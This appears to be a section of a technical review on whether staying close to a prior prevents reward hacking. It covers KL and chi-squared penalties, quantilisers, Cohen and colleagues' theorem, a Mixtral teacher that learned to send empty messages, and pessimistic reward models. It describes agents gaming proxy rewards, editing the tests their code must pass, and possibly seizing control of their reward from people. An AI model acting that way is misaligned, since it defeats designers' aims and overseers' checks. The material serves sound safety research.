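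All four models then received the same further training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained earlier on responsible examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. After the further training, even the model trained earlier on harmful examples behaved better than the ordinary one, possibly because it represented more clearly the behaviour that the training was meant to remove.

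Developers may not need to repeat all of pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained another model on 500 million tokens of responsible examples, about a tenth of the original amount, just after midtraining. After the same further training, it chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such examples throughout. Starting early may still help, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that earlier safety training produces more robust models.

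The models trained on examples of responsible behaviour scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. The model trained on these examples throughout training had the largest drops, 11 points on two reasoning tests. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The questions measure which of two actions a model chooses, and the models were too weak to be tested on carrying out a plan. In a separate experiment, responsible examples didn't prevent models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data. Tice and colleagues didn't test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which now makes up a large part of training at leading companies.

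## Whether a prior prevents reward hacking

Reinforcement learning can undo the good behaviour in a prior if other behaviour earns more reward. Designers usually can't write down everything they want, so they train the agent on a proxy reward that approximates it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The aim is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Cars trained on this proxy learned to block the on-ramps by stopping on them. The average speed rose because traffic on the motorway moved freely, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises the proxy through behaviour that works against the designers' true aim.

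A prior might prevent reward hacking. People hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, and when they drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Average speed fails as a proxy for commute time only for behaviour that people rarely show. If a penalty keeps the cars driving roughly as people do, the proxy should still work.

### How far the policy can go before the true reward falls

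In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a language model moves away from its prior. They used one reward model as a stand-in for the true ("gold") reward and trained language models on a simpler proxy. As the KL divergence from the prior grew, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, even though the proxy score was still rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

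gain in true reward = d · (a − b ln d), where d = √KL,

and a and b depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data behind it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain returns to zero when d is e times larger, which means about 7.4 times the divergence. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.79 after 20 nats, drops to 0.79 at 100 nats and disappears at 148.

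Larger language models gained less from this training but over-optimised by about the same amount. Best-of-N sampling also over-optimised, but at a smaller divergence than reinforcement learning.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tried adding a KL penalty. It let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve. In their set-up, the penalty controlled how far the model moved from the prior but did not steer it in a better direction, so stopping training early could have achieved the same result.

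*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted these models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Many of the models had learned to exploit length, but correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

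To use the curve, a designer has to know where the true reward peaks, but can't measure the true reward during training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak must depend on how many human comparisons were used to train the proxy, and examines how the KL budget should grow with that number. A budget that suits one reward model may be far too large for another trained on less data.

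### Capping the probability of each plan

If the prior gives an action a one-in-a-million probability, an agent that always takes it incurs a KL penalty of 13.8 nats each time. The agent will still take the action if the proxy reward for it is high enough.

Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter limit called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks the prior's possible plans by proxy reward, then draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping the prior's relative probabilities within that fraction. No plan can be more than 1/q times as likely as under the prior. With q = 1%, a plan with a prior probability of one in a million has at most a one in ten thousand chance of being chosen.

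This quantiliser diverges from the prior by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, on the usual measure, KL divergence. An agent limited only to the same KL divergence could choose the one-in-a-million plan 38% of the time, thousands of times as often as the quantiliser.

The cap also limits harms that nobody has thought of. If plans drawn from the prior cause an average of 0.001 units of such harm, the quantiliser's plans cause at most 0.1 on average. But the cap also limits good plans. An honest plan that is much better than anything people usually do, and just as rare, also has less than a one in ten thousand chance of being chosen.

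The designer has to apply the cap to whole plans, because an agent that quantilises each of ten successive actions at 1% can make a sequence of actions up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the prior. The same compounding weakened the *SPoRt* accident bound. A cap on probabilities also limits reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Best-of-100 sampling has the same cap of 100, and best-of-N sampling still over-optimised in the 2022 experiments.

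### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues looked for conditions under which staying near a prior provably prevents reward hacking. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the prior visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the prior does. This definition excludes rewards that were unrelated to the true reward from the start, and mediocre policies that are no worse than the prior.

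Their guarantee follows from a short argument. Shift and scale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the prior. The proxy p then equals r·t + √(1 − r²)·e, where t is the true reward and e is an error that is uncorrelated with t. In the worst case, the agent raises its proxy score by finding situations where e is large. How far it can raise the average of e depends on the chi-squared divergence,

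χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1,

where μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a, and μ₀(s, a) is the same share for the prior. A quantity with a standard deviation of 1 under the prior can't shift its average by more than √χ². Therefore

rise in t ≥ ( rise in p − √(1 − r²) · √χ² ) / r.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.72)/0.8, or 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.25 standard deviations.

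The proxy can't rise by more than √χ². A guarantee with r = 0.8 therefore requires the agent to achieve at least 60% of the largest proxy gain possible at its divergence. With r = 0.3, the agent has to achieve 95%, so a weak proxy leaves almost no room for improvement that the designer can trust.

### Why measure visited states and use chi-squared

The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions, while this guarantee compares how often the agent reaches each situation. Small changes in action can add up to a very different outcome. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, an agent gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the prior's action probabilities, but over time the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw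 and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent, because there are no later states for the reply to affect. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

The guarantee also uses chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, which grows slowly, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. Suppose the prior takes an action one time in a million, and an agent takes it 1% of the time but otherwise copies the prior. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100. A KL penalty would therefore be very small even though the agent takes the action 10,000 times more often than the prior does.

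### Tests in simulation

The share of time an agent spends in each state has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish states visited by the agent from states visited under the prior. They use its output to estimate the divergence between the two sets of visits, and subtract a penalty based on that estimate from the proxy reward. They alternate between training the agent and training this network.

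They tested the method on traffic control, glucose control and a simulated pandemic, where the agent sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political cost. They also trained a chatbot, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In a fifth, illustrative environment, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher (less negative) is better.

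| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| KL, states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
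| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the prior every time. The ordinary KL penalty prevented this in all five environments, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations the agent did no better than the prior. A penalty that compared visited states and actions improved glucose control, where the agent performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

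The choice of chi-squared over KL mattered less. The best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on visited states. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty on states alone did worse than the ordinary KL penalty on actions. For the chatbot, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference within the variation between runs.

These results show each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. A designer can't do this in practice. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation r, which also depends on the true reward. The designer could estimate r by asking people to judge a sample of the prior's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that penalties on visited states worked well over a wider range of strengths, so an imprecise estimate may be good enough.

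### Staying close to an imitator

The experiments above measured divergence from a prior that the designer trusted. When the prior is a model of trusted people, the penalty keeps the agent close to the model, but not necessarily to the people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the gap between the model and the people becomes dangerous as agents grow more capable.

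Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button, and a model of the operator gives pressing it a probability of 1%. The model is excellent by the measure that behavioural cloning minimises, since the operator's policy diverges from it by only 0.01 nats. But an agent allowed to diverge from the model by up to 4.6 nats can press the button every time. The agent's divergence from the operator is then infinite, but the penalty measures only its divergence from the model.

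A better model of the operator would not by itself prevent reward hacking, because a good model should be uncertain in situations it has no data on. If nobody has ever seen the operator during a flood, the model can't rule out that the operator would press the button then, and the agent can exploit this uncertainty. Remedies for false confidence in cloned robot priors, such as a Gaussian process or posterior behavioural cloning, deliberately give more probability to actions the demonstrator has not taken. This helps an agent explore when the reward is accurate, but it also allows more hacking when the reward is flawed.

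### The theorem and its proof

Cohen and colleagues make the argument precise for an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the demonstrator, and averages the programs' predictions using those weights.

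The theorem concerns the moment when some event E happens for the first time. It says that there is then a policy with nearly the highest possible reward whose divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is below a fixed limit. The proof constructs the policy:

1. Take any program that explains the demonstrations. Write a modified version that behaves identically until E happens and then searches for the plan with the highest reward.
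2. The modified program needs some extra code to describe E, the reward function and a target score, plus a short search routine. Call the extra length Δ bits. Its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Because E has never happened, both programs have made exactly the same predictions. No amount of data so far can have changed the ratio of their weights.
4. The same is true of every program, so at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total belief is in programs that maximise reward after E.
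5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximising policy gives it. Taking logarithms, the divergence is at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

(The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit, but the proof supports this one.)

The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps maximising reward, because the agent uses its budget only once, when it switches. After that, it behaves as the modified programs predict. It can also save its budget by imitating the prior until a suitable event occurs.

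More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that the training data don't include. If the data already include a flood, the agent has to wait for something that takes more code to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

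How worrying the limit is depends on Δ. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats, which is a lot for a single answer from a language model. But in the last section's example, a small departure on each token of a 1,000-token answer came to 20 nats. An agent allowed 20 nats per answer would reach 693 within 35 such answers in one continuing task. A tight limit on the agent's total departure over its lifetime would still constrain it, as Cohen and colleagues accept.

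The theorem also shows only that a harmful policy can fit within the budget. This matters only if training finds such a policy and near-maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues think near-maximal reward would be bad if a real-world agent could secure its reward permanently only by taking control of that reward from people. No current system is capable enough to test that assumption directly.

Replacing KL with total variation distance, the measure behind the multitask method TVPO, would make reward hacking harder to prevent. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the prior is a perfect copy of the trusted person. With a limit of 0.1, an agent could put a tenth of its probability on a disaster that the person would never cause. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything to which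 the prior gives zero probability.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model that was close to the state of the art in early 2024. An agent with untuned Mixtral as its prior played a teacher in a written conversation, and another copy of Mixtral played the student. A small sentiment model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens.

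The researchers first tried the usual penalty on each token but could not find a strength that worked. A weak penalty became irrelevant once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a network that can't exceed a total KL budget for the episode, and raised the budget gradually during training to either 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to draw empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. Later ones used little of it, because Mixtral predicts that a conversation with several empty messages will continue that way. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. With a budget of 10 nats, it couldn't send empty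 messages on every turn, but it used most of the budget trying, with moderate success.

The language model GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the agent with the larger budget won, with margins of error of 2 to 5 points.

| | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the prior | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 nats against the prior | 15.3 | 29.0 |
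| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 | 14.3 |

If real teachers behaved like the trained agent in one conversation out of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, the agent's divergence from real conversations would be roughly 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in any training data shows a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student who says something like "I didn't want to bother you". The agent was therefore probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour, and further from it than from the model of human behaviour.

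Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on episodes twice as long with the same total divergence budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the divergence per token is small, so they advise developers to track the total divergence.

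The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and three at 10. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run because its agent earned much less reward than the others, which they took as a sign of insufficient training. Discarding it is reasonable when studying what a strong optimiser does, but one of the four 10-nat runs still did not fully exploit the reward. The experiment also does not confirm the whole argument. In the theorem, the harmful policy is simple because maximising reward is simple to describe, whereas silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The damage was also mild, since ignoring a student is rude and unhelpful but not catastrophic.

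### When a few errors are enormous

How much protection a KL penalty gives also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large values are extremely rare, relaxing the penalty can make the optimal policy's true utility arbitrarily high. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that very large values are rare but not negligible, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the prior.

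An agent can greatly increase its proxy reward while staying close to the prior if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that under the prior, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², so errors above 10,000 occur once in 100 million actions. If the agent takes such an action 1% of the time and copies the prior otherwise, its average proxy reward rises by at least 100, but its divergence from the prior is only 0.13 nats. If it instead seeks errors above a million in 0.1% of actions, the average rises by at least 1,000 and the divergence falls to 0.02 nats. The agent's usefulness hardly changes in either case because it still copies the prior in at least 99% of actions. If the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 100 would require a divergence of at least 5,000 nats.

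The first of these policies has a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000, so a chi-squared penalty would detect it. But the guarantee based on correlation doesn't cover this case, because the correlation is undefined when the errors have infinite variance, as they do here.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. They warn that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities and could appear in future sources of reward. For example, an agent rewarded in money might face a few enormous mispriced opportunities. Light tails alone don't make optimisation safe either. The gold scores in the 2022 experiments fell without any sign of unlimited proxy rewards, so ordinary errors can also cause harm once the agent has moved far enough from the prior.

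### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced in 2022. The pessimistic imitator keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help.

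Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The imitator goes through them in order and keeps each one whose weight is at least a set fraction, say 0.2, of the total weight up to and including that model. The first passes easily. The next passes because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9. The last fails because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The two models that remain make these predictions:

| | Wait | Call a colleague | Press the button | Ask for help |
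|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the models the imitator keeps include a correct model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator is then no larger than its KL divergence from the imitator, so keeping the policy close to the imitator also keeps it close to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never press the button, the imitator gives pressing it zero probability, whatever the reward.

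To keep the correct model with a probability of 99%, the fraction has to be smaller than 1% of that model's starting weight. If the model is a complicated program, its starting weight is tiny, so the imitator has to keep a huge number of alternatives, and it asks for help whenever they disagree. Requests become rarer with experience. The cubed probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite, so the imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate forever. But this result doesn't show how many requests a person would have to answer before they become rare.

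The 2024 paper does not include a practical version of this imitator, so it has no experiment with one. It suggests that several separately trained networks might stand in for the set of models. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. In the robot experiments described earlier, averaging several networks did not fully eliminate false confidence, which supports their caution.

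Even a perfect version would limit what the agent can do. Cohen and colleagues expect it to let the agent perform somewhat better than a person, but an agent that must stay close to human behaviour will miss any solution that no person would consider.

### Making the reward harder to hack

Other researchers have tried to correct the reward so that the agent relies less on the prior for protection. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune the reward model to give low scores where it might be wrong. In each round, the current reward model picks the best of 64 answers sampled from a language model. Training then lowers the reward model's score for that answer relative to a reference answer, while requiring the model to keep predicting people's recorded preferences, so scores stay high only where those preferences support them.

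One test of a pessimistic reward model used a language model with one billion parameters to summarise online posts. A larger language model judged how often the summaries were better than human ones. Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model produced a win rate of 7.2% at a divergence of 193 nats, while training on the pessimistic one produced 40.8% at 114 nats. A policy can therefore move far from its prior and still perform well, so divergence alone is a poor sign of hacking. But the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty reached 40.2% at only 9 nats, so the pessimistic model offered almost no gain over the penalty on this task. It did better at continuing film reviews with a positive tone, where it scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the KL penalty.

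The method still relies on the prior to find the reward model's mistakes. A best-of-64 policy stays within ln 64 (about 4.2) nats of the model that supplies its samples, and the theoretical guarantee covers only policies of this kind. The final summarising policy was more than 100 nats from its reference, so its good result is encouraging but not covered by the guarantee.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) train image generators with a KL penalty that applies only to images whose reward looks suspicious. They compare each image's rank under the proxy reward with its average rank under two other reward models. An image that ranks above 95% of its batch under the proxy but only 35% on average under the others gets a suspicion score of 0.60, the difference between the two. The penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the highest scores. GARDO also periodically resets the prior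 and gives extra credit to good images that differ from others in their group.

In one experiment, the proxy checked whether images contained the right objects in the right arrangement. The table also gives three measures not used in training, and a measure of variety.

| | Proxy | HPSv3 | PickScore | ClipScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
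| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 28.5 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the proxy score of unpenalised training with much less loss of quality. The ordinary penalty still gave better images by HPSv3 and PickScore, two estimates of human preference, and by those measures GARDO's images were slightly worse than the prior's. The advantage of a lighter penalty was clearer on a task that the prior could rarely do. After training on pictures of one to nine objects, GARDO produced exactly ten objects 38% of the time, compared with 9% for training with a strong KL penalty and 1% for the prior.

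The approach needs reward models that make different mistakes. If all three overrate the same kind of image, GARDO has no reason for suspicion.

Gradient regularisation, which the last section compared with a KL penalty on school mathematics, penalises large gradients of the reward rather than distance from the prior. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacked rewards tend to be fragile. For example, a judge may accept a wrong answer because of one odd arrangement of brackets but reject it if the arrangement changes slightly. They use this penalty because the gradient grew sharply when their model began to fool its judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

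To estimate the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. This raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the added time was relatively small. On a broad set of instructions, the method beat the KL penalty at all three model sizes. The largest model, with three billion parameters, had a win rate against reference answers of 59.2% with this method, compared with 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with no penalty. The benefit was greatest when the reward model was weak.

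Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer could also have a stable reward, in which case their method might encourage hacking. They did not see this in their experiments, but the silent teacher may be an example, because a policy that outputs almost nothing will still do so after a small change to its weights. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, while a language model's actions are tokens from a fixed set.

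### Bad habits in the demonstrations

All the limits on divergence assume that the prior's behaviour is acceptable. Cohen and colleagues require only that the demonstrators avoid the particular outcomes the designer wants to prevent. If some demonstrators cause those outcomes, the prior will reproduce them, and reinforcement learning may make them more common.

Suppose that 5% of the programmers who supplied the demonstrations cheated by editing the tests their code had to pass, and that the proxy reward is for passing those tests. If cheating earns 1 more reward than honest work and α is 0.5, the KL-regularised policy cheats 28% of the time. Cheating every time would add only ln 20, or 3.0, nats to its divergence. A quantiliser that samples from the top 1% of actions cheats every time if the cheats earn the highest scores, because they fill the whole of that 1%. The pessimistic imitator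 doesn't prevent cheating either, because its models all predict that programmers sometimes cheat.

The definition in *Correlated Proxies* has the same gap, because it counts an agent as hacking the reward only if the agent does worse than the prior. An agent that cheats exactly as often as its demonstrators is therefore not hacking under this definition, even if the designer objects to the cheating.

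Common faults are easy to find. If 5% of demonstrations involve cheating, a designer would expect to see about ten cases in a random sample of 200, though the same sample would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million fault. The designer could then correct the reward or remove the cheating examples, but removing them may not be enough. It may work better to keep the bad examples and label them as bad, as with the robot prior SAFER.
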